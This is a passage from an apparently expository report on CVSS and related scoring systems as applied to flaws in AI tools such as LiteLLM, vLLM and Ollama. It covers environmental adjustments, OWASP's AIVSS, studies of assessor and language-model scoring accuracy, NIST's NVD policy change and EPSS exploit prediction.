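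Local belongs to the same set as Adjacent, so its score depends on the small deduction within the set. In this group, the set is four steps deep and Local is one step below the top, so the calculator takes a quarter of the gap between 8.7 and the next set's score of 7.0, which is 0.425. It then averages this with zeros for three other groups in which the flaw is still at the top, giving a deduction of 0.11. The result, 8.59, rounds to 8.6.

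Exploit Maturity is the only metric in its group, so each change of value moves the flaw to a different set. With no reported exploit, the internet-facing server's score falls from 9.3 to 8.1, twice the drop from adding a firewall, and the firewalled server's score falls from 8.7 to 6.3. A public proof of concept with no known attacks lowers the 9.3 by only 0.4, less than a firewall does. FIRST gave this metric more influence in version 4.0 than its predecessor had, partly in response to complaints that many base scores were too high.

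No control lowers the score by a fixed amount. The intrusion-prevention signature takes 0.1 off the score for a server on the open internet, but 1.0 off if the server is already behind a firewall. The lookup table has a separate entry for each combination, so an owner has to recalculate the score from the whole vector.

The threat metric does not make up for the firewall's small effect on the score, because exploit evidence is usually the same for every owner. Once attacks on the LiteLLM flaw began, the left-hand column applied to all vulnerable gateways. A public gateway then scored 9.3 and a private one 8.7, just when owners most needed to know which to patch first. Before the attacks, a low score could have been falsely reassuring, because "Unreported" means only that the owner knows of no exploit, and attackers may still have one.

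### What the data are worth

Version 4.0 also lets owners rate how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system matter to them. Each rating defaults to High, which FIRST defines as meaning that a loss is likely to have a catastrophic effect on the organisation or people associated with it. Owners can lower any of the three to Medium or Low.

FIRST's example of a Low security requirement is a screen that shows the menu in an office cafeteria. The menu is public, a false menu would do little damage, and people could ask the staff about lunch if the screen failed. Setting all three requirements to Low lowers a score of 9.3 to 8.9. A LiteLLM test server with an empty database would therefore score only 0.4 lower than a production server full of keys.

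Version 3.1 treated the default as a middle setting, so an owner could use these metrics to raise a score as well as lower it. FIRST recommended setting confidentiality to High for any system that stores login credentials without encryption. That setting multiplies the weight for confidentiality by 1.5, which would raise the score of the flaw that only reveals a gateway's keys from 7.5 to 9.3. Under version 4.0, the same flaw stays at 8.7 because the default is already High.

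Other version 4.0 adjustments can still raise a score. FIRST describes a component whose risky function normally requires administrator rights, in an organisation that grants those rights without checking who the user is. The owner can change Modified Privileges Required from High to None, which would raise the score from 8.6 to 9.3 for a flaw that gives full control of an AI tool. An owner who has switched off a tool's login should therefore recalculate too.

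### Reading the consumer guide's tables

Some reductions in the consumer guide look much larger than those above. Most of its examples build on earlier ones, so a row that names one control can include several others. The last column here gives the score for each control by itself.

| Control named in the guide | Score in the guide | Other controls included | Score with this control alone |
|---|---|---|---|
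| Intrusion-prevention signature | 7.7 | Firewall | 9.2 |
| Server runs only at certain times | 7.7 | Firewall, signature | 9.2 |
| Access limited to administrators | 7.3 | Firewall, signature, limited running time | 8.6 |
| Document sandboxing | 5.4 | Firewall, signature, administrators only | 8.6 |
| Encrypted data | 4.6 | Firewall, signature, administrators only, sandboxing | 8.8 |

Encrypting the database alone lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.8, but someone who reads only the description could conclude that it lowers the score to 4.6. The vectors beside the scores list all the changes, so a careful reader can avoid this mistake.

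One row is also mislabeled. It describes a flaw with "no reported exploits" and gives a score of 6.4, but the vector contains the value for a public proof of concept. With no reported exploit, the score would be 4.4. The row also calls the value for no reported exploits "Unproven", while the version 4.0 specification calls it "Unreported".

The lowest scores depend on document sandboxing, which opens a suspicious file in an isolated environment before a user sees it, making the user harder to trick. This would not help with the LiteLLM flaw, because an attacker can send a request straight to the gateway without tricking anyone. The row for servers that run only at certain times is more relevant to AI. FIRST has in mind software build servers, which exist only during a build, but a Ray cluster started for one training job is similar. However, this condition alone lowers the score by just 0.1.

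### When the network is closed but the input is not

Modified Attack Vector describes the route an attack takes, but it has no separate value for input that an attacker sends through a trusted program. The company with the chat site could say with high confidence that its vLLM server is unavailable from the internet and lower the attack vector to Adjacent. That would lower the score from 9.3 to 8.7 on a version 4.0 vector equivalent to the published 9.8. Yet if the site accepts video links and passes them to the server, a customer anywhere in the world can still reach the flawed code.

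Another FIRST rule could mislead the company even more. When one system receives malicious data over a network and passes it to a separate, vulnerable system, FIRST says the attack vector should be Local. Its example is a browser that saves a malicious document, which a vulnerable office program then opens. If the vulnerable program receives the data itself, the attack vector should be Network. An analyst who applied the Local rule literally to the chat site and the model server behind it would score the flaw 8.6, even though any customer could attack it from home.

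A Local setting can also be wrong for a server that listens only on 127.0.0.1. A proxy may forward outside requests to it, and a web page in a developer's browser may be able to send it requests, as one Ray flaw allowed.

### Scores of zero

Physical is the lowest-scoring attack vector, and it still gives the flaw a score of 7.0. The metric has no value for a flaw that attackers cannot reach. The calculator returns 0 only if all six impact metrics are set to None, so changing the attack vector cannot produce a zero.

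A vulnerability in a library function that a product never calls scores zero for that product. FIRST reasons that without an interface to the faulty code, no one can exploit it, so it has no impact on the product. The function stays unused wherever the product runs. The same argument doesn't justify setting every impact to None for a disconnected laptop, because someone can reconnect it in a few seconds.

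A score of zero may be hard to find in public data, even when it is justified. NVD does not assess vectors with no impact, because it holds that a flaw without any impact should not have a CVE record. That makes sense for the library, which does have a vulnerability. But the owner of a product that contains the library and never calls the faulty function needs a statement from the product's maker.

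### FIRST's reply, and the cost of better scores

FIRST responds to most of these complaints by saying it never intended base scores to stand alone. In 2019 it wrote that a base score should not be used by itself to assess risk, and listed exposure and threat among "factors outside the scope of CVSS". For version 4.0 it introduced names that show which metrics a score includes. CVSS-B is the base score, CVSS-BT adds threat metrics, CVSS-BE adds environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE includes all three. FIRST describes CVSS-BTE scores as much closer to risk, at least for organisations that use the extra metrics fully and automatically.

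This is a fair defence of the standard, because anyone who treats a published 9.3 as a measurement of their own exposure is ignoring its instructions. It is a weaker defence of the environmental adjustment the standard offers as a remedy, since adjusting for a firewall lowers the 9.3 only to 8.7. A full assessment can produce much lower scores, but a large part of the reduction may come from exploit evidence or from controls unrelated to who can connect.

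Other organisations have built rules around the scores. According to FIRST in 2019, the payment card industry's standard required merchants that process credit cards to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or more. A system with any of the vulnerabilities in the first table above would fail that test, even if the flaw were the one that requires physical access and has no reported exploit.

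Adjusting scores also takes work. FIRST's consumer guide sets out a maturity model in which an organisation starts with base scores, then adds threat data, and finally adds environmental data. Threat data come second because free sources such as the KEV catalog exist and software can look up vulnerabilities in them. Environmental data have to come from the organisation itself, with few if any outside sources. A company that follows this order will add evidence of exploitation to its scores before it adds any information about exposure.

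The main source of environmental data is an asset database, which lists an organisation's machines and often records where each is on the network. A program can use this data to lower the attack vector for a whole subnet at once. FIRST concedes that these databases are usually far from complete or accurate and take considerable work to keep up to date. It considers careful manual analysis impractical for an organisation with tens of thousands of systems. The maintainers report large efficiency gains from their own use of environmental metrics, but they give no figures for the gains or the resources required.

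AI tools are likely to be among the harder assets to record. A developer can install Ollama on a laptop without telling anyone and open it to the network by changing one environment variable. The asset database might list the laptop and its subnet correctly but miss the Ollama server, its bind address and any tunnel to the outside. An automatic adjustment based on the subnet would then lower the score of an exposed server.

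Owners also have to decide for themselves how much each defence should change the score. FIRST provides examples but no official list that matches controls to metric values, so two companies with identical firewalls could reach different scores without breaking the rules. FIRST suggests that managers sign off on changes that matter for an audit.

### Losses that fit the impact metrics badly

The impact metrics describe some harms poorly, and better data on deployment would not help with that. Confidentiality and integrity concern a system's data, and availability concerns whether the system works. Three kinds of loss that matter for AI tools only partly fit these categories.

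Stolen computing time counts as a loss of availability, since FIRST includes attacks that consume processor cycles. But the metric measures only how much the owner loses use of the system. Suppose a flaw lets strangers run prompts on a company's graphics processors without seeing or changing any data, and the servers slow down slightly. The assessor would choose Low for availability and None for the other impacts, which gives 6.9 under version 4.0 and 5.3 under version 3.1. The score would be the same whether the intruder used one cheap processor for an hour or a large cluster for a month. If the flaw gives the attacker full control of the server, the stolen computing time adds nothing to the score, because all three impacts are already High.

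CVSS treats an altered model as a loss of integrity. A flaw that only lets an attacker replace the weights file scores 8.7. The assessor can also count damage to other systems that rely on the model's answers, but only if that damage is reasonably certain, and it may be hard to predict how a subtly altered model will affect its users. Owners can go further if tampering could predictably cause major injuries. They can set the integrity impact on other systems to Safety, which raises a score of 9.3 to 10.

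Actions by AI agents are harder to fit into the CVSS impact categories. An agent is a program in which a model uses tools, for instance to send email or make purchases. If an attacker's message causes an agent to send a payment it is permitted to send, no data have leaked, no file has been corrupted and the service still works. The closest category is probably integrity, since FIRST includes in it cases where a user can deny having taken a critical action because the system kept no adequate log. That covers the missing record of who ordered the payment, but FIRST leaves financial losses to the owner's wider risk assessment.

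### OWASP's scoring system for AI

The *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a project of the software security non-profit OWASP, tries to cover these gaps. AIVSS, as it stood in August 2025, argues that CVSS does not account for manipulated inputs, models that change through retraining, or harm to society. It keeps most of the CVSS 3.1 exploitability metrics, with the same weights, and adds nine metrics for AI.

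The nine metrics cover the model's robustness, the sensitivity of its data, ethical implications, the importance of its decisions, adaptability, the adversarial attack surface, weaknesses over the life cycle, governance, and threats to language models in the cloud. Assessors rate components of each metric from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most severe. The formula multiplies the nine metrics together, then by a factor from 1.0 to 1.5 for the model's complexity.

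The AIVSS component closest to stolen computing time is financial impact, which scores 0.7 or more if a system risks large losses and has no safeguards. An altered model would come under data integrity, which scores about 0.8 if someone could change the system's data without detection and about 0.2 if digital signatures would reveal the change. The agent's payment fits financial impact well, since one of OWASP's examples is a system whose errors could lead to large unauthorised transactions. Each of the three losses therefore fits an AIVSS component, but none of the metrics measures how much computing power is at stake.

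Multiplying the metrics can give a severe system a low total. If each metric uses the same scale as its components, a system that scores a severe 0.8 on all nine has a product of only 0.13, and one that scores 0.5 on all nine has a product of 0.002. A score of 0 on any one metric, the best possible result, makes the total 0 however bad the other eight are. An average would avoid these problems, though its weights would still need justification.

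Many of the added metrics also describe the AI system as a whole rather than the individual flaw. Two flaws in the same gateway would get much the same ratings for governance, bias and data sensitivity, even if one exposed every key and the other exposed only a version number. Those ratings could help an owner decide which of several systems matters most, but they would be less useful for deciding which flaw in one system to fix first.

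AIVSS is a separate scheme and does not meet FIRST's conditions for extending CVSS. An extension may not change existing definitions or constants, and must put new metrics in new groups. AIVSS gives Scope a numerical value, which it does not have in CVSS 3.1, and adds a societal impact metric to the existing environmental group. AIVSS and CVSS scores for the same flaw are therefore not comparable.

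AIVSS lets owners adjust for network exposure the same way CVSS does, through a Modified Attack Vector with the same four values and weights. Its metric for the adversarial attack surface comes closer to input reachability, because it rates how open a system is to various attack techniques. But it gives the whole system one rating. For the company with the chat site, that rating would not show that customers can reach the flaw in vLLM but not the one in LiteLLM.

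## Studies of whether assessors agree on scores

When two people using the same version of CVSS give a flaw different scores, they must have chosen different metric values. Researchers have measured how often this happens by having many people score the same flaws. NVD also publishes how often its values match those of a CNA, and several teams have tried language models as assessors.

### The same flaws, scored by 196 people

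Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. In the winter of 2020–21, each participant read descriptions of four flaws and scored them under version 3.1. The researchers took the correct answers from FIRST's published examples of similar flaws.

The researchers concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope because experienced assessors had told them that assessors argue about these metrics even for common types of flaw. The other five metrics depend more on knowledge of the particular software, which a short description rarely provides. Because the researchers chose cases they expected to be difficult, their figures don't apply to flaws in general.

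| Flaw | Metric | Participants' choices | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious document opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local about 60%, Network 40% | Local |
| Malicious content opened in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network about 70%, Local 30% | Network |
| Interception of network traffic | Attack Vector | Network about 60%, Adjacent nearly 30% | Network |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 76%, None 24% | Required |
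| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 58%, None 42% | Required |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. The victim of a reflected attack has to click a crafted link, while the victim of a stored attack only has to visit the affected page. FIRST counts both as user interaction, but many participants did not count just visiting a page.

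The Acrobat question is the most relevant to AI tools, because a malicious document resembles a malicious model file that a developer downloads and opens in Ollama. Some participants rated the attack vector as Network because the file comes from the internet, and others chose Local because the flawed program doesn't handle network traffic. If the model file gave the attacker full control of the computer, the flaw would score 7.8 as Local and 8.8 as Network.

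Participants agreed least on Scope. They scored it for five flaws, and each time about 60 per cent chose Unchanged and 40 per cent chose Changed. The correct answer was Changed for the two cross-site scripting flaws and Unchanged for the other three, so participants' choices hardly varied with the correct answer. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses". CVSS version 4.0 dropped the metric, but assessors must make a similar judgement when they rate subsequent systems.

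Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on the number of correct answers, and neither did FIRST's training courses, though few participants had taken one. Participants who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring did better, but about 30 per cent had never read them. When asked what the Availability metric covers, 57 per cent wrongly included the availability of data, while 38 per cent correctly answered that it covers only the performance and operation of the affected component.

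Some participants worked backwards from the score they wanted. One was rating a weakness that helps attackers only when combined with another flaw, and chose Physical as the attack vector to bring the score down to Low. Anyone who later read that rating would conclude that an attacker needed physical access to the machine.

Published scores may vary less than these answers because participants scored alone in the survey. More than half said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work, and most ask a colleague when they are unsure.

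### Scoring a flaw again after nine months

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two flaws they had rated before and two new ones. Wunder and colleagues report that 68 per cent of them changed the severity label of at least one of the two repeated flaws. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43 per cent) had a different label, with 27 higher and 24 lower.

Two of the four repeated items were minor weaknesses that attackers can't exploit by themselves, such as a web server that reveals its version number. It is unclear whether CVSS should apply to such weaknesses at all, but assessors changed their ratings about as often for them (26 of 59) as for the ordinary flaws (25 of 59). Part of the disagreement between assessors therefore seems to come from inconsistency within each assessor, which choosing better-qualified people would not remove.

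### What NVD's figure for GitHub means

GitHub issues the CVE records for LiteLLM and many other open-source AI tools. Its metric values matched those of NVD analysts 81.6 per cent of the time in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/03/2026* (2026).

The percentage measures agreement on individual metric values, not on scores. NVD compared 40 records with eight values each, and 261 of the 320 values were the same. The other 59 differed, an average of about one and a half per record. A single different value is usually enough to change a score, so the percentage does not mean that four out of five GitHub scores match NVD's.

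The sample is also small and changes constantly. Eight months earlier, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/02/2025* (2025) showed a match of 70.6 per cent, or 226 of 320 values. GitHub may have moved closer to NVD's interpretation since then, or the later 40 flaws may have been easier to score.

NVD uses these figures to decide how far to trust each CNA. According to NVD's *Understanding Acceptance Levels*, a CNA is a "Reference" if less than 70 per cent of its values match NVD's, a "Contributor" from 70 per cent and a "Provider" from 95 per cent. NVD treats its own values as correct and audits only a tenth of a Provider's scores, according to *CVSS precedence in NVD and Fortify SCA*, a guide from the security vendor Debricked. A low match could therefore mean that the CNA made mistakes, that NVD did, or that some flaws can reasonably be scored in more than one way.

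An independent project by Gamblin compares the scores in NVD with those in GitHub's Advisory Database every six hours. Gamblin advises against treating its conflict rate as a rate for all CVEs. According to RogoLabs' *Methodology*, only about 4.5 per cent of the CVEs in the data have scores from both sources, and they are not a random sample. About 8 per cent of the conflicts are differences of exactly 0.1, which may come from how calculators round. In another 7 per cent, a CNA supplied the score attributed to NVD.

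### How one value changes a deadline

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for SolarWinds as of 06/05/2026* (2026) shows that assessors can agree on most individual values and still disagree somewhere in most vectors. For SolarWinds, which makes network management software, 257 of the 320 values matched (80.3 per cent), but only four of the 40 vectors matched completely.

On at least 11 of the 40 records, SolarWinds and NVD differed only on Scope, and changing it moved the flaw between Critical and High. SolarWinds had chosen Changed each time, and NVD's analysts chose Unchanged because they could not identify a security boundary that the attack crossed. For five of these flaws, SolarWinds' values give a score of 9.6 and NVD's give 8.8. For four others, the scores are 9.1 and 7.2.

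Differences in individual values can also cancel out in the overall score. On one record, NVD disagreed with five of SolarWinds' eight values, including the attack vector, but their scores were 4.8 and 4.4, both Medium. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two assessors understood a flaw the same way.

The attack vectors mostly matched. In two cases NVD changed Adjacent to Network because, it said, the analyst lacked information. NVD described a similar policy on a page archived in 2020. Its analysts assumed the worst when a maker withheld details, and they scored a flaw 10.0 if they had no details at all. A rating of Network can therefore mean that the assessor knew too little about the product to rule out a remote attack.

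For flaws that score 9.8 under version 3.1, like those in LiteLLM and vLLM, choosing a less severe value for any one of the four attack-difficulty metrics lowers the label from Critical to High or below. The label stays Critical if only one impact metric is given a less severe value. A deadline based on the label can therefore change when assessors disagree about whether an attacker needs an ordinary account, but usually not when they disagree about whether the attacker can also crash the server.

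Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, note that service agreements require makers to fix critical flaws within a short time, such as 15 days. They describe a flaw in Nextcloud's desktop program, which synchronises files with a server. The original report did not settle whether the attack vector was Local, Adjacent or Network. The published rating uses Network and gives a score of 9.1. Changing only the attack vector to Local lowers the score to 7.7, and the 15-day limit would no longer apply.

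Some rules also specify whose score to use. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has required providers to use NVD's version 3 score as the original risk rating wherever one exists, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, so a provider's deadline can depend on how one NVD analyst interprets Scope. Flaws in AI tools can also receive competing scores, as with the two given to vLLM's PyNcclPipe flaw.

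### Language models as assessors

A model could score thousands of flaws a day, and it would remove some of the inconsistency between people if it always applied the metrics the same way. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, tested six models on more than 31,000 CVE records. They gave each model only the description of a flaw and had it choose the eight CVSS version 3.1 values. They withheld the CVE identifier because models that had it could recall the published vector instead of working it out.

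OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, matching 79 per cent of the recorded values on average, but always choosing the most common value for each metric would have matched 57 per cent.

| Metric | Always the most common value | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 73% | 88% |
| Attack Complexity | 84% | 85% |
| Privileges Required | 50% | 72% |
| User Interaction | 63% | 89% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 76% |
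| Integrity | 37% | 78% |
| Availability | 40% | 68% |

GPT-5 was good at recognising remote attacks and attacks that require user interaction. It was weakest on Availability and Privileges Required, and it did barely better than a fixed guess on Attack Complexity. Several models tended to choose Network where the record had Local, and the models often chose None where the record required user interaction, both of which raise the score.

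GPT-5, a 2025 model, read only a few sentences about each flaw, yet its average match with the official record was almost as high as the 81.6 per cent match between GitHub and NVD. Both figures count individual metric values, but the comparison is rough because the records and reference values differ.

The models also made many of the same mistakes. All six were wrong about Availability on 28.7 per cent of the flaws, and combining their answers raised the average by only about one percentage point. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame descriptions that leave out necessary facts, but inconsistent records could also be a cause. If human assessors split 60 to 40 on a question, a model that always gave the majority's answer would still disagree with about 40 per cent of the records.

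Models were less accurate on bug bounty reports, which are longer than CVE descriptions and include the finder's account of the damage. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. They treated the vectors agreed on by the software's maker and the finder as the correct answers. With the best prompt, models put 49.58 per cent of the flaws in the right severity band. Always answering Medium would have been right for 39.17 per cent. Further training on similar reports raised the best result to 56.25 per cent, which the researchers call optimistic because they used the test reports to choose the training settings.

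The errors were mostly upward. Whatever the model and prompt, at least 45 per cent of the scores were too high, and in the worst combination 91 per cent were. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low flaws. Feng and colleagues trace the errors to three habits, based on a close reading of four reports:

- Models count damage that the finder only suggests. One flaw let an attacker overwrite files but disclosed no data, and every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality High.
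- They treat serious damage as a change of Scope, even when the attack crosses no security boundary.
- They fill gaps in the report with the worst plausible answer.

The third habit may not always be an error. Feng and colleagues hold that an assessor should score only what the report supports. But NVD's analysts also chose Network when they lacked information, and FIRST tells assessors to assume a reasonable worst case for libraries. Some of the models' high scores were probably consistent with normal NVD practice.

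The reference scores have their own bias, since finders usually earn more for more severe flaws. Feng and colleagues compared Huntr's score with NVD's for four reports and found that three pairs differed. One flaw scored 9.3 on Huntr and 8.8 in NVD, so only Huntr's score rated it Critical. Another, which let a user change an account's email address without entering a password, scored 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in NVD.

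Most of the models in the main test were old by October 2026, when the study appeared. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, on the four reports, with access to the CVSS specification and a programming tool. It made no arithmetic mistakes. It reasoned that an attacker could use the email flaw to go on to reset the password and take over the account, which the finder had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers separated the finder's claims from the demonstrated effects, it gave 4.2. Four reports are too few to estimate an error rate for current models, but the example suggests that better reasoning can also help a model build longer chains of possible damage.

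Luxembourg's computer incident response centre already publishes severity labels predicted by a model for flaws that have no CVSS score. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) describe the system in *VLAI*. They trained a small language model on over 600,000 vulnerability descriptions, and it chose the right label for 82.8 per cent of test items and about 85 per cent of a set of new flaws that later received official scores. These results are far better than those on Huntr reports, perhaps because official descriptions use standard phrases that a trained model can learn to associate with labels. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn that a product's maker could lower the predicted severity by leaving out a phrase such as "remote code execution".

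### Whether more context helps

If missing facts cause many of the errors, giving a model more information should help. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoSA*, gave their system the code surrounding a flaw. In one example, the flaw is in a function that decodes GIF images. The function's code doesn't show where the images come from, but another part of the program can fetch them over the internet, which supports a rating of Network.

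CoSA starts from the flawed function and follows the calls into and out of it. A language model selects the relevant code and summarises the evidence for each metric, and a smaller trained model chooses the values. CoSA gave the right severity label for 47.22 per cent of flaws, against 41.27 per cent for the best model that saw only the flawed function. The extra code improved accuracy on User Interaction and Attack Complexity but reduced it from 73.41 to 67.86 per cent on Attack Vector, the metric closest to network reachability. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the added context doesn't consistently strengthen the clues on which Attack Vector depends.

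Pan and colleagues added information about the affected product, such as its function and how people use it. This information settles the Nextcloud case, since a program that shares files through a server is likely to receive them over a network. Their full system, which also uses screenshots and is trained for the task, beat the best alternative by 5 to 35 per cent, depending on the measure. Off-the-shelf models did much worse than older systems trained for the task, even when the prompt defined the metrics.

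Neither team supplied deployment context, such as the address a server listens on or the firewall in front of it. Jiang and colleagues leave deployment files for future work. Their current test could not give credit for using such information, because its correct answers are published base values. If an Ollama server accepted only local connections and a model therefore rated the attack vector Local, the test would mark that answer wrong. A fair test would need environmental scores that owners had checked against their own machines.

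### NIST stops giving routine second scores

Until 15 April 2026, NIST's policy was to score every flaw for NVD, even if the CNA had already scored it (NIST, 2026). NIST no longer routinely scores flaws that arrive with a CNA's score, and it prioritizes certain categories of record when adding scores and product data. Other records still appear in NVD, but they are labelled "Lowest Priority", with no date set for analysis.

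The reason is that submissions of CVE records rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. In the first three months of 2026, they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST added data to almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any previous year, but still could not clear a backlog that dated from early 2024. Jafarikhah and colleagues put the size of the NVD team at 21 people. NIST moved all backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

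Choosing the metric values is probably a small part of this work. The median assessment in Wunder and colleagues' survey took five minutes. Jiang and colleagues cite a count of 48,185 CVEs published in 2025. Scoring them all at that speed would take about 4,000 hours, or about a year's work for two people. NIST's analysts also have to list the affected products, and five minutes leaves little time to investigate an unfamiliar program.

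NIST gives priority to flaws in what it calls critical software and to those in CISA's KEV catalog. A flaw in any AI tool qualifies once CISA lists it as exploited, as happened with LiteLLM. Until then, a flaw in vLLM, Ray or Ollama qualifies only if the tool falls into one of NIST's other priority categories. NIST admits that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and it accepts emailed requests to analyse particular records.

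A priority vulnerability doesn't always get a second severity score. GitHub had already scored the LiteLLM flaw, so under the new policy NIST had no routine reason to add its own score.

### Relying on the maker's score

NIST justifies the change by arguing that a second score duplicates work. A vendor that acts as its own CNA knows the code and its usual settings, and can publish its score with the CVE record. NVD's analysts sometimes knew less, as their notes on flaws in SolarWinds software show. In such cases, the second score was another interpretation of the same incomplete description.

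SolarWinds' values don't show a consistent attempt to play down its own flaws, although makers have a reason to do so. The company rated at least 11 flaws Critical that NVD rated High. For another flaw, however, it rated all three kinds of damage Low, which gives a score of 6.3. NVD found nothing in the record that limited the damage, and its values give 8.8. An owner who saw only SolarWinds' score would have put that flaw in the Medium queue.

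GitHub, by contrast, issues records for software that other people write. But many scores in its Advisory Database come from the software's maintainers or from other CNAs, according to RogoLabs, so its scores are not necessarily independent of the makers.

Without NVD's analysts, scores are also less comparable between products. The analysts disagreed with product makers and probably with one another, but they all followed one set of internal rules. A company that ranks a LiteLLM flaw against a SolarWinds flaw is now also comparing the scoring habits of two CNAs, one of which may choose Changed for Scope much more readily than the other.

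The change will also weaken the checks on CNAs, because NVD can measure agreement only on records it scores itself. NVD was already not fully enforcing those checks. Its report lists SolarWinds as a Provider, the level that requires a 95 per cent match, although SolarWinds's match was 80.3 per cent. In a notice on its *Collaborative Vulnerability Metadata Acceptance Process (CVMAP)* page, NVD says it has suspended demotions because of delays in its own work.

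## Studies of whether high scores predict attacks

Even if assessors agreed on every metric value, the score might still be a poor guide to which flaws attackers use. To test this, researchers take the scores a set of flaws had on some date, find out which of those flaws attackers later exploited, and count how many of the exploited flaws a patching rule based on those scores would have selected.

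### Coverage and efficiency

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms "coverage" for recall and "efficiency" for precision. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a prioritization rule selected, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploited.

Suppose there are 1,000 known flaws and attackers exploit 50 of them in the next month.

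| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch everything rated 7 or above | 500 | 40 | 80% | 8% |
| Patch 500 flaws at random | 500 | 25 | 50% | 5% |
| Patch what a better predictor selects | 80 | 40 | 80% | 50% |

Selecting half of all flaws at random would cover 50 per cent of those exploited, so the score's 80 per cent coverage is partly due to the number of flaws it selects. The score improves on random selection by raising efficiency, the share of selected flaws that are exploited, from 5 to 8 per cent.

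Efficiency also depends on how common exploitation is. If attackers exploited 100 of the flaws and the first rule caught 80 of them, its efficiency would double to 16 per cent, although the score would be no better at separating dangerous flaws from harmless ones.

In all these studies, "exploited" means that someone noticed and recorded an attack. Some researchers use data from attack sensors and others use CISA's KEV catalog, and the choice greatly changes the results.

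### A method from cancer research

*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) uses the method that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Medical researchers compared patients with similar people who did not have the disease and looked back for a risk factor. The paper treats exploitation as the disease and a high CVSS score as the suspected risk factor.

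*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the design and first results. It compares 1,277 flaws that the antivirus company Symantec had seen in attacks with the 49,599 flaws then in NVD, which had scores under version 2 of CVSS.

Their raw counts can be used to calculate coverage and efficiency. A rule of patching everything rated 6 or above would have selected 56 per cent of the vulnerabilities in NVD, with coverage of 79 per cent and efficiency of 3.6 per cent. Raising the threshold to 9 would have increased efficiency to 8.7 per cent but reduced coverage to 48 per cent.

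Raw counts can be misleading because Symantec might watch some kinds of software more closely than others. So Allodi and Massacci drew random samples of flaws with impact ratings similar to those of the exploited ones, and repeated the sampling 400 times. They did the same with flaws that had public proof-of-concept code, and with flaws in exploit kits, the packaged attack tools that criminals sell.

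| Where the flaws came from | Exploited, if rated 6 or above | Exploited, if rated below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| NVD | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Public proof-of-concept code | 11.8% | 1.3% |
| Exploit kits on sale | 81.7% | 20.0% |

Allodi and Massacci conclude that patching by score alone reduces risk by only 3 or 4 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for wearing a seat belt. This comparison understates the value of CVSS scores, because their figure is the difference between two small percentages, while the seat-belt figure is a relative reduction. In relative terms, the high-scoring NVD flaws were more than three times as likely to be exploited. Matching the samples on impact also removes part of what the score measures, which probably makes it look weaker than it is.

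Their other finding is better supported. Whether criminals were selling an exploit for a flaw predicted attacks far better than its score did, although only ten of the exploit-kit flaws were rated below 6. The attack vector was a poor predictor, because 87 per cent of all flaws in NVD could be attacked over a network, compared with 97 per cent of the exploited ones.

Symantec's products mostly saw mass attacks on ordinary users, so these results do not cover attacks aimed at a single organisation.

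### What EPSS predicts

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors will record any attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do. A FIRST working group oversees EPSS, and a company called Empirical Security trains the model. The scores are free and change daily.

Version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, used 1,477 variables for each flaw. Most identify the product's maker (1,096), the type of weakness (188) or key phrases in the description (147). Others record the CVSS metric values, the flaw's age, public exploit code, mentions on Twitter, and whether the flaw appears in hacking tools or in the KEV catalog. The model combines many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

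The model learns from attack records kept by Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise, which run intrusion detectors and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers). An attempted attack counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw.

None of the variables in EPSS describes an owner's network. Expel, a security monitoring company, reports an EPSS probability of 89 per cent for the LiteLLM flaw. Like the CVSS base score, that figure is the same whether the gateway is on the open internet or a private subnet. EPSS also can't show whether a customer's video link reaches a vLLM server behind a chat site.

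EPSS estimates the chance that sensors somewhere in the world will record an attempt to exploit a flaw, which limits one use that Jacobs and colleagues propose. They suggest combining EPSS probabilities to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one flaw on a given machine. Two independent flaws at 50 per cent each would give 75 per cent, whether the machine is a public server or a laptop with no network connection.

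### How EPSS did in its makers' tests

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) compared the first version of EPSS, which was small enough to run in a spreadsheet, with a rule of patching only flaws with a CVSS score of 10. The rule selected 432 flaws and covered 14.9 per cent of the exploited ones. EPSS reached the same coverage with 61 flaws.

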